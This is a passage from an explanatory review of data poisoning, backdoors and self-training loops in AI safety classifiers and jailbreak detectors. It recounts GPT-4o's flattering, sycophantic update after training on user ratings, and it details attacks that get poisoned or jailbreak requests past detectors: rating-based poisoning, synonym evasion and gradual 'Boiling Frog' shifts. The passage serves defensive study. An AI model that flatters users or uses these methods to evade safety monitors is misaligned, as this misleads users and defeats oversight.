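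|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.6% | 0.04% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 9.6% | 0.2% | 4.6% |
| 10% | 3.4% | 37.8% | 2.7% | 24.4% |
| 30% | 22.0% | 60.5% | 7.6% | 40.1% |

Poisoning 1% of conversations had almost no effect on polite users, but it made the chatbots much more likely to answer abuse with abuse. Weeks and colleagues suspect that BlenderBot resisted the poisoning better because its developers had trained it on conversations chosen to show empathy and other good traits.

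Weeks and colleagues also planted a backdoor, a fault that shows only when a message contains a feature chosen by the attacker, in this case a particular word. The attacker wrote a harmless message containing the word and followed it with a toxic one. With 10% of conversations poisoned, the BART chatbot gave toxic replies to 75% of messages that contained the word and to 1.3% of those that did not. Weeks and colleagues note that earlier backdoors in text classifiers worked more than 99% of the time at the same poisoning rate. Classifiers may therefore be easier to backdoor than chatbots, although attackers in classifier experiments normally control whole training examples and not just one side of a conversation.

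In one part of the study, Weeks and colleagues used a toxicity classifier to remove toxic examples before retraining. With 30% of conversations poisoned, this filter cut the BART chatbot's rate of toxic replies to toxic messages from 60.5% to 5.9%. They then let an attacker with no access to the filter replace words with synonyms until a different, publicly available classifier no longer classified the messages as toxic. The filter missed many of these messages, and the rate was 36.7%. A developer who uses an existing classifier to clean the next one's training data could face the same problem.

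The study used only synthetic conversations and did not model user accounts, so its results cannot show how many accounts an attacker would need or how soon a provider would notice them.

### Training on thumbs ratings

Developers also use ratings to train the language models behind chatbots, and even honest ratings can have unwanted effects. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, using an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). The updated model flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

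OpenAI's case involved a chatbot and no attacker. The company concluded that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user feedback had probably added to the resulting flattery. It could not separate the effect of the user ratings from that of the other changes. Its tests had generally looked good. A trial with a small number of users had also looked good, partly because it too measured whether people liked the answers.

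In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied what a malicious user could do by upvoting and downvoting a chatbot's answers. The attacker can choose the prompt and the rating but cannot write the answer, so the prompt asks the chatbot to flip a coin and give a true statement for heads or a false one for tails. The attacker then upvotes the answer if it is false and downvotes it if it is true. In one test, the false statement was that a "wag" is an African animal, when no such animal exists.

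The main experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, an openly available model, trained on 2,000 rated answers, 200 of them from the attacker. The model then had to choose between a true and a false statement about wags, with no mention of a coin. The share of false choices rose from 5% to 51%, and to 65% when the attacker had also included the question "What is a Wag?" in the prompts. Random guessing would give 50%, so the simpler attack removed most of the model's preference for the truth, while the version with the added question gave it some preference for the falsehood.

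The attack worked better with false financial news. The model chose the false headline 34% of the time before the attack and about 81% afterwards. It still did so 73% of the time with only 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones. In a programming test, the attack made the model switch off a security check on web connections in 60% of its solutions to open-ended tasks.

The results were much weaker when the model answered questions about wags or the news in its own words. It reverted to its earlier knowledge even when 40% of 5,000 training examples were malicious. With 5,000 malicious examples out of 10,000, it gave false answers 16% of the time. Hillel and colleagues think a large enough number of malicious examples would succeed, but few attackers could expect to supply half of a provider's feedback. A second training method, DPO, also had small effects, 11% in the multiple-choice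 test and 5% in open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues describe these as comparable to the main results, which seems overstated.

These results all come from chatbots, so the percentages are not predictions for a safety classifier. But a classifier chooses between only two answers, so the multiple-choice tests are probably a better guide to its weaknesses than the open-ended ones. The attacker's job would also be simpler and would not require the coin, because the attacker writes the text that the classifier judges and only has to get the provider to accept the wrong label for it.

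## Classifiers that label their own training data

In self-training, a developer retrains a classifier on new data labelled by an earlier version of it. Any attacks the earlier version missed are labelled harmless, so an attacker does not need to file false reports to corrupt the labels.

Developers use self-training because paying people to label a million requests a day would be very expensive, whereas the classifier has to score every request anyway.

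### How errors reinforce themselves

The developer first trains a version of the classifier on examples that people have labelled. That version labels the next week's traffic, and the developer adds those messages to the training set as if the labels were correct. The developer then trains and releases a second version, which labels the following week's traffic, and the cycle repeats. Many systems use only the labels that the classifier is most confident about.

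A classifier can learn from its own answers as long as the traffic changes slowly. *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025), a study of malware detectors, illustrates this with two groups of points that gradually rotate. A fixed dividing line ends up misclassifying most of the points, but a line that is refitted to its own latest guesses after every small turn keeps the groups apart, because most of those guesses are right. Similarly, a classifier may recognise a new jailbreak because it resembles an old one. After training on the new jailbreak, the classifier can recognise others that resemble it.

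Mistakes can spread in the same way. Suppose 100 messages in a week use a new jailbreak. If the classifier catches 80 of them, most of the labels for this jailbreak are correct, and the next version will probably catch more. If it catches only 10, the next training set contains nine wrong labels for every correct one, and the next version will probably let even more through. Leaving out uncertain decisions does not help if the classifier labels the messages harmless with high confidence. Alam and colleagues call errors that reinforce themselves like this "self-poisoning".

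*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) measures how many wrong labels a malware detector can tolerate. The researchers added malicious Windows programs that other software had altered to evade detection to the training data, and labeled some of them harmless, as an earlier classifier might have done. In one collection, the added programs improved the detection of altered malware when up to 10% of them had wrong labels, and worsened it when 20% or more did. When all the labels were wrong and the added programs made up 0.5% of the training data, the share of altered malware that evaded the detector rose from 26.1% to 92.8%. The detector's score on ordinary test data stayed at 0.996 out of 1, so a routine test would not have revealed the damage. In a second, more varied collection, the added programs still helped with 20% wrong labels, so the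 share of wrong labels a detector can tolerate depends on the data.

Self-training can also fail suddenly. DroidEvolver, a detector of Android malware, learned from its own labels after the first round of training. Alam and colleagues describe a later study in which its performance collapsed when it was tested with a more realistic ratio of harmless apps to malware. An improved version also deteriorated quickly when it learned only from its own labels.

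One remedy is to set separate confidence thresholds for the "malware" and "harmless" labels. Alam and colleagues do this because malware changes faster than harmless software, which makes detectors less confident about it. With a single threshold, the detector would discard many of its correct "malware" labels and keep most of its "harmless" ones. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) describes another remedy, in which analysts first label a few informative samples so that the detector partly adapts before labeling the rest.

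### Ten months of jailbreaks

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested self-training on a jailbreak detector. Its dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. The harmless requests come from WildChat. About 900 of the jailbreaks come from online forums and similar sites, and the researchers checked these by hand.

The other 3,000 are simulated. Piet and colleagues collected 76 prompts from JailbreakChat, a website where people shared jailbreaks and voted on them. For each day they drew ten prompts at random, favouring those with many or quickly rising votes, and inserted a different harmful request into each. This imitates how a jailbreak spreads after someone publishes it.

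The detector was a small open language model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, which the researchers trained on the first month of data with human labels. Without updates, its false negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. They compared this detector with two that they retrained every week:

| | Jailbreaks caught at a 1% false positive rate | Jailbreaks caught at a 0.1% false positive rate |
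|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Weekly retraining on the detector's own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Weekly retraining on human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

Self-training worked as well as having humans label every message. In the final month, at a 0.1% false positive rate, the self-trained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 94.5% for the detector that was never updated. Monthly retraining was enough to get this result.

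The dataset probably makes self-training look easier than it would be on live traffic. Each of the 76 prompts appears about 40 times on average, so the same prompt will keep appearing after a detector has learned to recognise it. Jailbreaks also make up about a sixth of the data. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector would wrongly flag about 20 harmless requests and correctly flag nearly 3,900 jailbreaks, so almost all its "harmful" labels would be right. On the invented day at the start, more than half of those labels would be wrong because harmful requests were much rarer. DroidEvolver's collapse is a reason to take this difference seriously.

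Self-training was much less effective when the detector started with only one week of human-labelled data. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector caught 97.5% of jailbreaks with weekly self-training, slightly fewer than the 98.0% it caught with no retraining. With monthly self-training it caught 96.7%. With human labels it caught 99.8% on either schedule. At a stricter false positive rate of 0.3%, however, weekly self-training was better than no retraining, catching 97.3% compared with 95.5%.

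Piet and colleagues also tried to save computing time by retraining only on the half of the messages the detector was least sure about. This version caught 97.8%, again just below the 98.0% without retraining, and a version using only the most uncertain tenth caught 96.8%. A classifier has the most to learn from uncertain messages when people label them, but it is also most likely to mislabel them itself, so they are a poor choice for self-training.

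The researchers ran these extra experiments only once, and the 98.0% figure has a margin of error of two percentage points, so self-training may not have been worse than doing nothing in these cases. The comparison with human labels is more convincing, since the detectors that retrained on those labels caught nearly everything.

Smaller models also gained little from their own labels. TinyLlama, about a third the size of the main detector, scored 93.5% without retraining, 94.6% with self-training, and 99.7% with human labels. When the researchers froze the larger model and trained only a final classification layer, self-training lowered the score from 96.4% to 95.6%. This could be a problem for the lightweight first stage of the two-stage systems described earlier.

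### Unfamiliar attacks

Piet and colleagues assume that attackers do not know about the detector or do not adapt their jailbreaks to it. Their results therefore show how self-training performs under drift, but provide little evidence of how it would perform under poisoning. They attribute self-training's success to how slowly shared jailbreaks changed in 2023. An attacker can change jailbreaks faster, or use a form of attack that is new to the detector.

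They tested the second possibility with AutoDAN and GCG, two methods that generate jailbreak text automatically. Among the prompts that drew a harmful answer from the main model, the detector caught 10% of the AutoDAN prompts and 14% of the GCG prompts. If it labelled these prompts for its retraining, it would mark nearly nine in ten as harmless. In Košťál and Jureček's first collection, mislabelling one example in five was enough to do damage.

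*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen et al., 2026) reports similar blind spots in a commercial safety classifier from the security company Sangfor, which has updated it largely automatically since April 2026. The March version had not learned about requests for help with gambling and caught only 43% of them. It also blocked 67% of harmless role-play prompts. Training the next version on its labels would have taught that version to make both mistakes.

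Sangfor avoids this by having language models write about 4,000 new examples for each threat, half of them harmful and half harmless. Each example is written to fit a label, and another AI agent checks that it does. The old classifier only helps choose which examples to keep. The system keeps every example it gets wrong or is unsure about, and some of the easy ones. After the gambling update, the classifier caught 98.9% of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged 1.5% of the harmless ones on the company's own test set, which was drawn mostly from its customers' traffic. A person still has to confirm each new threat before an update begins, which Ming and colleagues say makes the loop harder to poison.

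A developer who relies on self-training needs to know when to stop trusting the classifier's labels. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) proposes an alarm that goes off when incoming attacks no longer resemble those from known sources. The developer could then pause self-training until someone examines the new attacks.

### Testing what a prompt does

Piet and colleagues built a second monitor that assesses a prompt by its effects. It first uses OpenAI's moderation service to check whether the main model gave a harmful answer. If so, a language model separates the prompt into the jailbreak and the harmful request inside it. The monitor then puts ten other harmful requests into the same jailbreak, each for a different kind of harm, and sends the resulting prompts to a test model.

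A prompt counts as a jailbreak if the test model's answers contain at least five kinds of harm. Counting kinds of harm instead of harmful answers helps exclude long stories that lead the model to ignore the new requests. Such a story might produce ten violent answers, but violence is only one kind of harm, so the story does not count as a general-purpose jailbreak.

The monitor caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, with a false positive rate of 1%. This is worse than the self-trained detector's result, but the monitor caught 51% of the successful AutoDAN prompts and 79% of the successful GCG prompts, compared with the detector's 10% and 14%. The monitor also did not lose accuracy over the ten months. Poisoning the detector does not change the monitor's labels, so the monitor can expose mistakes that self-training would repeat.

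The monitor's labels are not accurate enough to go straight into a training set. If 1,000 of about a million requests in a day were harmful, a false positive rate of 1% would mean nearly 10,000 harmless requests marked as jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues suggest using the monitor to flag possible new threats for human analysts. A provider might get fewer false alarms than the researchers did, because their test model, Mistral 7B, sometimes answers harmful requests even without a jailbreak.

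An attacker could also try to evade the monitor, which misses jailbreaks that work for only one request and depends on the moderation service to recognise harmful answers. The attackers described earlier, who had Claude refer to chemicals as food flavorings, might fool that service too.

### Loops that go wrong without an attacker

When an input classifier blocks a request, the main model never answers it, so nobody sees whether the answer would have been harmful. Suppose a classifier wrongly blocks farmers' questions about storing fertiliser. In self-training, every blocked question becomes another example of a harmful request, which makes the next version more likely to block similar questions. Unless a farmer appeals, nothing in the data contradicts the classifier. Piet and colleagues' monitor would not correct this mistake either, because it needs an answer to work from and a blocked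 request has none. A developer would have to generate answers to blocked requests privately and check whether they are harmful.

The same gap exists wherever a decision determines what the decision-maker observes. An employer finds out how well people perform only if it hires them. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models software that sends police to places where they have found crime before. The model is an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each of two districts. Every day someone draws a ball, puts it back and sends an officer to the district of that colour. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

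Suppose the urn starts with 60 red and 40 black balls, and the officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime on each visit to either district. Over 1,000 days, the officer will on average visit the red district 600 times and find 60 crimes, and visit the black district 400 times and find 40. The urn then holds 120 red and 80 black balls, so the red district still gets 60% of the visits although crime is equally common in both. Collecting more data in this way will not correct the imbalance.

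If the chances differ, for instance 10% in one district and 11% in the other, the officer eventually goes only to the district with more crime. Ensign and colleagues prove this, but the proof does not mean that it happens quickly. Starting from 50 balls of each colour, the second district's average share would be only about 61% after nearly 13,000 recorded crimes. It happens much faster if old records expire. The next table shows the average result if each week's visits depend only on the crimes found the week before:

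| Weeks | Share of visits to the district with the 11% rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 20 | 87% |
| 30 | 95% |
| 52 | 99% |

A split in proportion to crime would give this district 52%. Ensign and colleagues ran a similar simulation with data on drug crime in Oakland. They started with 609 balls for one district and 379 for another, and each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing each day. The first district should have received 56.7% of the visits, but its share drifted towards 100% over 1,000 days. Adding crimes that residents reported reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

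A safety team can create this kind of loop by looking for missed attacks mainly where it has found them before, and software can do the same. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a safety classifier that retrains only when a prompt looks unfamiliar. Ming and colleagues tested it on misinformation about territorial disputes, written in ordinary language. The wording did not look unfamiliar, so the classifier never retrained and continued to miss most of the harmful prompts.

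Ensign and colleagues' solution is to discard records according to how often the police visit each district. If the police spend 90% of their time in one district and 10% in the other, the method drops 90% of the crimes they find in the first and 10% of those they find in the second. In the simulation, the visits then settled at about the right proportions. A safety team could get the same effect by giving more weight to findings from traffic it rarely checks. If reviewers read one in 1,000 of the messages the classifier lets through, each missed attack they find should count as 1,000. Weighting can't help with traffic that nobody checks, because there are no findings to weight.

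Finding missed attacks through random checks takes much more reading than finding false alarms. In the invented day, a reviewer who read 100 randomly chosen blocked requests would find about 53 harmless ones. Only 100 of the 998,101 requests that got through were harmful, so the reviewer would have to read about 10,000 of them to find one harmful request. A reviewer who read one in 1,000 would find a missed attack about once every ten days.

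### Poisoning data that has no labels

Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, showed that an attacker can exploit the labels a model guesses without supplying any false ones. In semi-supervised learning, which is related to self-training, a model learns from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, guessing the missing labels as it trains. Carlini attacked image classifiers trained this way, aiming to make a classifier give one chosen picture the wrong label, such as "bird" for a particular picture of a dog.

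The attacker takes a picture of a bird that is already among the labelled examples and blends it with the picture of the dog in many small steps:

blend = (1 − α) × bird + α × dog

Here α rises from 0 to 1, so the first picture is the bird and the last is the dog. The attacker adds all these pictures to the unlabelled data. The classifier soon learns to call the first picture a bird. The second looks almost the same, so the classifier guesses that it is a bird too. It then trains on that guess and extends the label to the third picture, and so on until it labels the dog a bird. A single unlabelled picture of the dog would not work, because the classifier would guess its label correctly.

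The attack worked in seven of eight attempts against FixMatch, the most accurate method that Carlini tested, when the blended pictures made up 0.1% of the unlabelled data, or about 50 pictures in a standard collection of 50,000. Across several methods and collections, the success rate was 67% at this level and 91% at 0.5%. The classifiers remained as accurate as before on other pictures. When the attacker did not know any of the labelled examples, about half of the attempts succeeded with 1% of the unlabelled data poisoned.

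More accurate training methods were easier to attack, probably because they learn more from the unlabelled data. Attacks rarely succeeded against older methods that reached only about 60% accuracy. More labelled examples protected some methods but not FixMatch, against which seven of eight attacks still succeeded with 4,000 labels.

Carlini also found a defence that identified every poisoned picture. During training, the model's prediction for an ordinary picture depends on many other pictures, whereas its prediction for a blended picture follows its prediction for the previous one in the chain. A developer can detect this pattern, remove the blended pictures and train again, which doubles the training time. Carlini expected later attacks to defeat this defence.

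An attacker could try something similar with text by starting from a harmless question and changing a few words at a time until it becomes a malicious request. It is unclear whether this would work on a safety classifier, because FixMatch updates its labels many times during one training run, whereas a classifier that retrains weekly on its own labels might extend the "harmless" label to only the next few versions of the text with each release.

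Later research turned to backdoors. *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (2025) cites studies in which almost all current semi-supervised methods were still highly vulnerable to specially designed backdoors in the unlabelled data. Several of the usual signs of a backdoored model were also missing. According to *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026), attackers can also plant a backdoor in a general-purpose model that learns without labels, and the backdoor can carry over to classifiers that others build on it.

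Some models update themselves continuously on unlabelled inputs while in use, which gives an attacker quick feedback. *R.I.P* (2024) describes an attack that makes such a model collapse by resubmitting inputs it has already misclassified. The attacker only needs to see the model's answers. The equivalent attack on a self-trained safety classifier would be to keep resending the jailbreaks it failed to catch.

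Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argue that some earlier studies exaggerated the danger by letting the attacker see the model's current weights or other users' inputs. They tested attacks on several image classifiers that adapt in use. The attacker knew only the original model and how the adapting model answered the attacker's own inputs. The results depended heavily on how the model updated itself. Under attack, the error rate on other users' pictures rose from 20% to 74% for TENT, which learns from every input without filtering. CoTTA, which averages its updates over time, started at 16% and stayed at or below 18% under every attack in the same test.

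Filtering out uncertain inputs gave only partial protection. EATA, which does this, had an error rate of 18% without an attack, 30% when the attacker sent pictures designed to confuse it, and 45% when the attacker sent pictures it would misclassify with confidence. Averaging updates worked better against both kinds of picture, but it might also make a safety classifier slower to learn a new jailbreak.

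## Small shifts that add up over many updates

An attacker can also move a classifier's boundary in steps, each too small to stand out. Suppose the safety classifier on a coding assistant allows questions about scanning one's own computer for weaknesses and blocks requests to break into a stranger's. The attacker sends many requests that the classifier barely allows, such as questions about scanning an office network. If the developer trains the next version on them as harmless examples, that version may allow requests slightly closer to a break-in, and the attacker sends those next.

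With self-training, the classifier would label the requests "harmless" automatically. Careful human reviewers would stop the gradual shift once the requests became harmful, though they would have no reason to reject the early ones.

### Moving an average

The simplest detector for which researchers have worked out how much effort this attack takes treats each item as a point in space, for instance by counting the words it contains. It takes the average of n past points and accepts a new point if it lies within a distance r of that average. Only accepted points join the data, so the attacker has to stay within that distance. The best place for an attack point is at distance r from the average, in the direction of whatever the attacker eventually wants the detector to accept.

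Call the current average c and measure positions along that direction. The first attack point then lies at c + r, and the new average is

(n·c + (c + r)) / (n + 1) = c + r/(n + 1)

The circle moves with the average, so the attacker can place the second point slightly further out. There are now n + 1 points in the data, and the second attack point moves the average by r/(n + 2). The k-th moves it by r/(n + k), so m attack points move it by

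r/(n + 1) + r/(n + 2) + … + r/(n + m) ≈ r·ln((n + m)/n)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Each point achieves less than the one before because it joins a larger pile.

For the same reason, a detector that keeps all its data gets slower at following drift. A developer can avoid this by letting old data fade, so that each new point always has a weight of 1/n. The new average is then

(1 − 1/n)·c + (1/n)·(c + r) = c + r/n

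Now every attack point moves the average equally far, and m points move it by rm/n. The table compares the two detectors for n = 1,000:

| Shift the attacker wants | Attack points needed if all data are kept | Attack points needed if old data fade |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5r | 650 | 500 |
| r | 1,700 | 1,000 |
| 2r | 6,400 | 2,000 |
| 3r | 19,000 | 3,000 |
| 5r | 147,000 | 5,000 |

Forgetting old data therefore helps a detector follow drift but also lets an attacker poison it with fewer points. The reduction is small for short shifts and very large for long ones. A strict sliding window, which deletes the oldest point whenever a new one arrives, is even more vulnerable. An attacker needs only about 1,700 points to shift the average by 3r, because each of the first 1,000 also removes a clean point that was keeping the average near its original position.

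Nelson and Joseph proved the logarithmic result in 2006. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, proved the linear one and looked for a safer way to discard old data. Deleting a random old point gives the same result on average as letting old data fade. They also tested deleting the old point nearest to the new one, which should keep the data varied. In simulations, the average still moved steadily towards the target, and it moved faster when each point had more features. With 100 features, a detector using this rule was easier to shift than one whose old data fade.

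A larger n slows the attack. With n = 10,000, a shift of 3r takes 30,000 points when old data fade, but the detector also takes ten times as long to follow legitimate changes in traffic.

### When other people's traffic pulls back

The figures in the table assume that every new point comes from the attacker. On a real service, other users keep sending ordinary messages, which pull the average back towards where it started. Suppose the attacker sends a share ν of the traffic and has already moved the average by a distance D. The next message pushes it forward by νr/n on average, while ordinary traffic pulls it back by (1 − ν)D/n. The two balance when

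D = r·ν/(1 − ν)

The attacker's share of the traffic limits the expected shift, however long the attack lasts. The limit is 0.053r with 5% of the traffic and 0.25r with 20%. A shift of 3r would require 75% of the traffic.

Kloft and Laskov proved this limit for a detector whose old data fade. The same limit applies if the detector keeps all its data, so in this model the detector's memory affects how fast the attacker can move the average, and the attacker's share of traffic determines how far. When the attacker sends 5% of the traffic and n = 1,000, the average moves 95% of the way to its limit after about 3,200 total messages if old data fade, and after about 22,000 if the detector keeps them.

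Keeping old data also slows recovery after an attack. Once the attacker stops, a detector whose old data fade undoes half of a small shift after about 700 ordinary messages, while one that keeps everything must double its whole collection to do the same. An attacker facing a detector whose old data fade therefore has to use the new blind spot quickly or continue the attack to maintain it.

The limit on D depends on the detector accepting ordinary messages throughout. If the circle moves so far that some of them fall outside it, they no longer enter the data, and less traffic pulls the average back. To prevent this, Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, add an alarm based on the false positive rate. If the rate exceeds a chosen limit α, the detector returns to an earlier safe state. The attacker's limit becomes

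r·(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

For ν = 5% and α = 0.5%, this is 0.058r, only slightly more than 0.053r. The developer can hold back new data, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the false positive rate reliably.

Poisoning a safety classifier might not raise its false positive rate, so monitoring that rate could miss the attack. A detector that accepts only inputs inside a circle of fixed size can accept new inputs on one side only by rejecting some on the other, so poisoning it causes false positives. A classifier that separates harmful from harmless requests can become more permissive without this tradeoff. Its false positive rate might even fall during the attack, which would look like an improvement.

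### A test with real web requests

Kloft and Laskov tested their results on 2,950 harmless requests from ten days of traffic to a research institute's web server. They also generated 69 malicious requests from 20 known exploits, which are inputs that make a vulnerable program run an attacker's code. The detector compared requests by the three-byte sequences they contained.

In one experiment, the detector started with 250 requests, and each new request replaced the nearest old one. The attacker supplied all the new requests and had to replace between 2% and 35% of the original set, roughly 5 to 90 requests, before the detector accepted an exploit. The attack progressed about half as fast as the formula for fading data predicts. An attacker who has to send valid web requests cannot always build one at the exact point the theory calls for.

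The other experiments mixed attack points with ordinary traffic. Getting an exploit accepted required a shift of 0.058r to 0.179r, depending on the exploit. According to the theory, the attacker would need 5.5% to 15.2% of the traffic. In simulations with fading data, the attack for the hardest exploit succeeded with 16% of the traffic and failed with 14%. For the easiest exploit, it succeeded with 6% and failed with 4.5%.

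The theory therefore predicted the outcome closely, at least for these two exploits. But all 20 started just outside the circle, so small shifts were enough. Even 5.5% is a lot of traffic on a busy service. If a million requests arrive each day, the attacker has to send 55,000 of them every day while ordinary traffic pulls the average back.

### Gradual poisoning of a network monitor

An attacker can shift a detector further with less data if the detector is sensitive to the kind of data the attacker adds. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) studied a detector that monitors a large computer network for floods of traffic, such as denial-of-service attacks. They used recordings from Abilene, a backbone network with 12 sites. Each week of data contained 2,016 readings of the traffic on 54 links, taken every five minutes.

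Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together, so a few patterns explain most of the variation. The detector finds these patterns with principal component analysis (PCA), which identifies the combinations of links whose traffic varies most. It treats variation along the four strongest patterns as normal and raises an alarm if they leave too much of a new reading unexplained.

The attacker in this study controls one site and plans to flood a particular route through the network. In the week before the flood, the attacker sends irregular bursts of junk traffic, called chaff, along the same route. Because PCA captures whatever varies most in the traffic, the retrained detector treats large swings on that route as more normal, and less of the flood stands out as unexplained.

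On clean data, the detector missed about 4% of floods. A week of chaff that increased average traffic along the route by 4% doubled the miss rate, and a 10% increase raised it to 24%. Huang and colleagues, a group that included many of the same researchers, later reported 28% for a 10% increase. The more effective of two ways to send chaff was to watch the site's own traffic and add the most when it was already high, which an attacker who controls the site can easily do.

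When an attacker adds a large amount of chaff in one week, much of it may never reach the training data if the operator removes every reading that the current detector flags before training the next one. The researchers therefore tried an attack they named Boiling Frog, after the folk tale about a frog that does not notice its water slowly heating. The attacker starts with a little chaff and increases the amount each week. The current detector lets most of it through, and the next version learns from it and lets through a little more.

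When the chaff grew by 5% a week, half of the floods got past the detector after three weeks. Huang and colleagues compared weekly growth rates of 1%, 2%, 5% and 15%. The faster rates succeeded within a few weeks, while the slower ones took many weeks but were harder to notice. Cleaning the data did not stop the attack because the detector doing the cleaning had learned from the previous week's chaff. Comparing each week only with the week before would have had the same weakness, but comparing each version of the detector with a fixed old one could reveal the accumulated change.

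This is stronger evidence about gradual poisoning than the theorems alone, because the ordinary traffic was real and other researchers had proposed the detector for practical use. But the chaff was added to recorded traffic, so the experiment could not test whether a network engineer would notice one route getting busier every week.

Rubinstein and colleagues first found that using more than four patterns did not help the detector resist poisoning. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) then presented a defence that changes how the detector measures variation. Ordinary PCA uses variance, which squares each reading's distance from the average, so a few extreme readings can dominate it. The replacement, PCA-Grid, uses the median absolute deviation, which is the middle value when the readings' distances from their median are put in order.

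For example, nine readings with the whole-number values from 96 to 104 have a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 2.6 and a median absolute deviation of 2. Adding one burst of 200 raises the standard deviation to 30 but the median absolute deviation to only 2.5. The median absolute deviation would still be 2.5 if the burst were 2,000.

The researchers combined PCA-Grid with a new alarm threshold that is also less sensitive to extreme readings. Huang and colleagues report that the combination greatly reduced the effect of outliers and could reject poisoned training data. The median resists extreme values only while they are a minority, so an attacker who can alter half of the readings can move it.

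### Attacks judged at the end or throughout

The attacker in the network study needed the detector to fail only once, during the flood, after several weeks of preparation. Another attacker might want a classifier to make mistakes for as long as possible. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, treat these as separate problems. In their semi-online setting, the attacker is scored only on the classifier at the end of the data stream. In the fully online setting, the score is the sum of the classifier's errors after every update.

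The semi-online setting describes an attacker who wants one particular release to fail when the developer retrains the safety classifier every week. The fully online setting applies to a classifier that changes after every message while it continues to make decisions.

Wang and Chaudhuri attacked linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. After each example, the learner changes its weights w as follows:

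new w = old w − η × (slope of the error at the old w)

The slope shows which way to change the weights to reduce the error, which includes a small penalty for large weights. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. Wang and Chaudhuri tried a constant rate, one that shrinks slowly (in proportion to 1/√t after t examples) and one that shrinks quickly (in proportion to 1/t).

The attacker knows the entire stream and its order in advance, and can alter a limited number of its 400 examples. The altered examples have to stay within the normal range of values, so the attacker cannot succeed just by sending enormous values. The streams contained handwritten digits, pictures of sandals and boots, features of spam and legitimate email, or artificial data. Without an attack, every classifier was more than 90% accurate.

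Attacks that took the order of the examples into account did more damage than an attack designed for a fixed training set, and more than reversing labels. With a constant or slowly shrinking learning rate, an attacker who cared only about the final classifier did best by altering examples near the end of the stream. An attacker who cared about every version did best by altering examples near the beginning or spread throughout. An early change affects more versions, but the attacker may have to repeat it as later examples weaken its effect.

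A weekly retraining job that reads messages in the order they arrived could give extra influence to whoever sends messages just before the cut-off. Shuffling the week's messages before training would remove this advantage.

The classifiers were generally easier to attack in the semi-online setting, and also when the learning rate shrank quickly. Shrinking steps protected the detector in the earlier example of the average, but there the attacker arrived only after 1,000 clean points. Wang and Chaudhuri's learner also began with a classifier trained on clean data, but with the quickly shrinking rate its first step was 400 times as large as its last for the same slope. An attacker who altered the early examples could overturn much of what the classifier had learned, and the later steps were too small to repair it.

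Wang and Chaudhuri recommend methods in which no single version depends heavily on a few examples, such as averaging the weights from the second half of the stream. They did not test this, but Su and colleagues' results for image classifiers that average their updates give the idea some support.

### Guarantees against attackers who react

The attacker in the circle example places each new point on the current edge. If the attacker instead sent every point to the original edge, the average could never move further than r, because an average cannot lie beyond the points being averaged. To shift it by 3r, the attacker has to react to changes in the detector, or at least predict them.

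Whether the attacker reacts to each update matters much less when the attacker sends only a small part of the traffic. An attacker who sends a share ν of the traffic and does not react can move the average by at most νr. At 5% of the traffic, this limit is 0.050r, compared with 0.053r for an attacker who reacts. At 50%, the limits are 0.5r and r. In this model, hiding the effect of each update from outsiders would therefore do little against someone who controls 5% of the traffic.

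Most guarantees against poisoning assume that the attacker prepares all the data before training starts. ServiceNow's *Certifying robustness against dynamic data poisoning*, a summary of research that the software company's staff presented in 2025, describes a guarantee against an attacker who sees the model after each update and can react to it. The method assumes that each new data point has a fixed probability of coming from the attacker, and calculates an upper bound on the damage that the attacker's best sequence of reactions could do.

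The researchers also use this bound to choose a learning rule that performs well on clean data and keeps the worst-case damage low. They need both criteria because a rule that ignored all new data would be safe from poisoning but would learn nothing. In their main example, the learner estimates the average of data drawn from a bell curve. They tuned the rule on 10 such curves from a set of 50 and tested it on poisoned data. Its estimates were much more accurate than those of a learner without the defence, across a range of learning rates and poisoning levels.

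ServiceNow suggests using the method for fraud detectors and for the reward models used to train chatbots, but in its summary it reports results only for averages. A developer would also need to know what share of the traffic attackers control, because the guarantee fails if the true share is higher than assumed. That share can be hard to measure, judging by the mass-produced Facebook accounts described earlier.

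### From averages to neural networks

Kloft and Laskov call their model "admittedly quite simple", but their theorems also cover detectors with more complicated boundaries, provided that the measure of similarity between two items stays the same. A large neural classifier does not meet this condition, because retraining changes how the network represents a message. Two requests that were far apart for one version may be close together for the next. The attacker's steps therefore can't be counted in units of a fixed distance r, and training on messages about one subject can change decisions about another.

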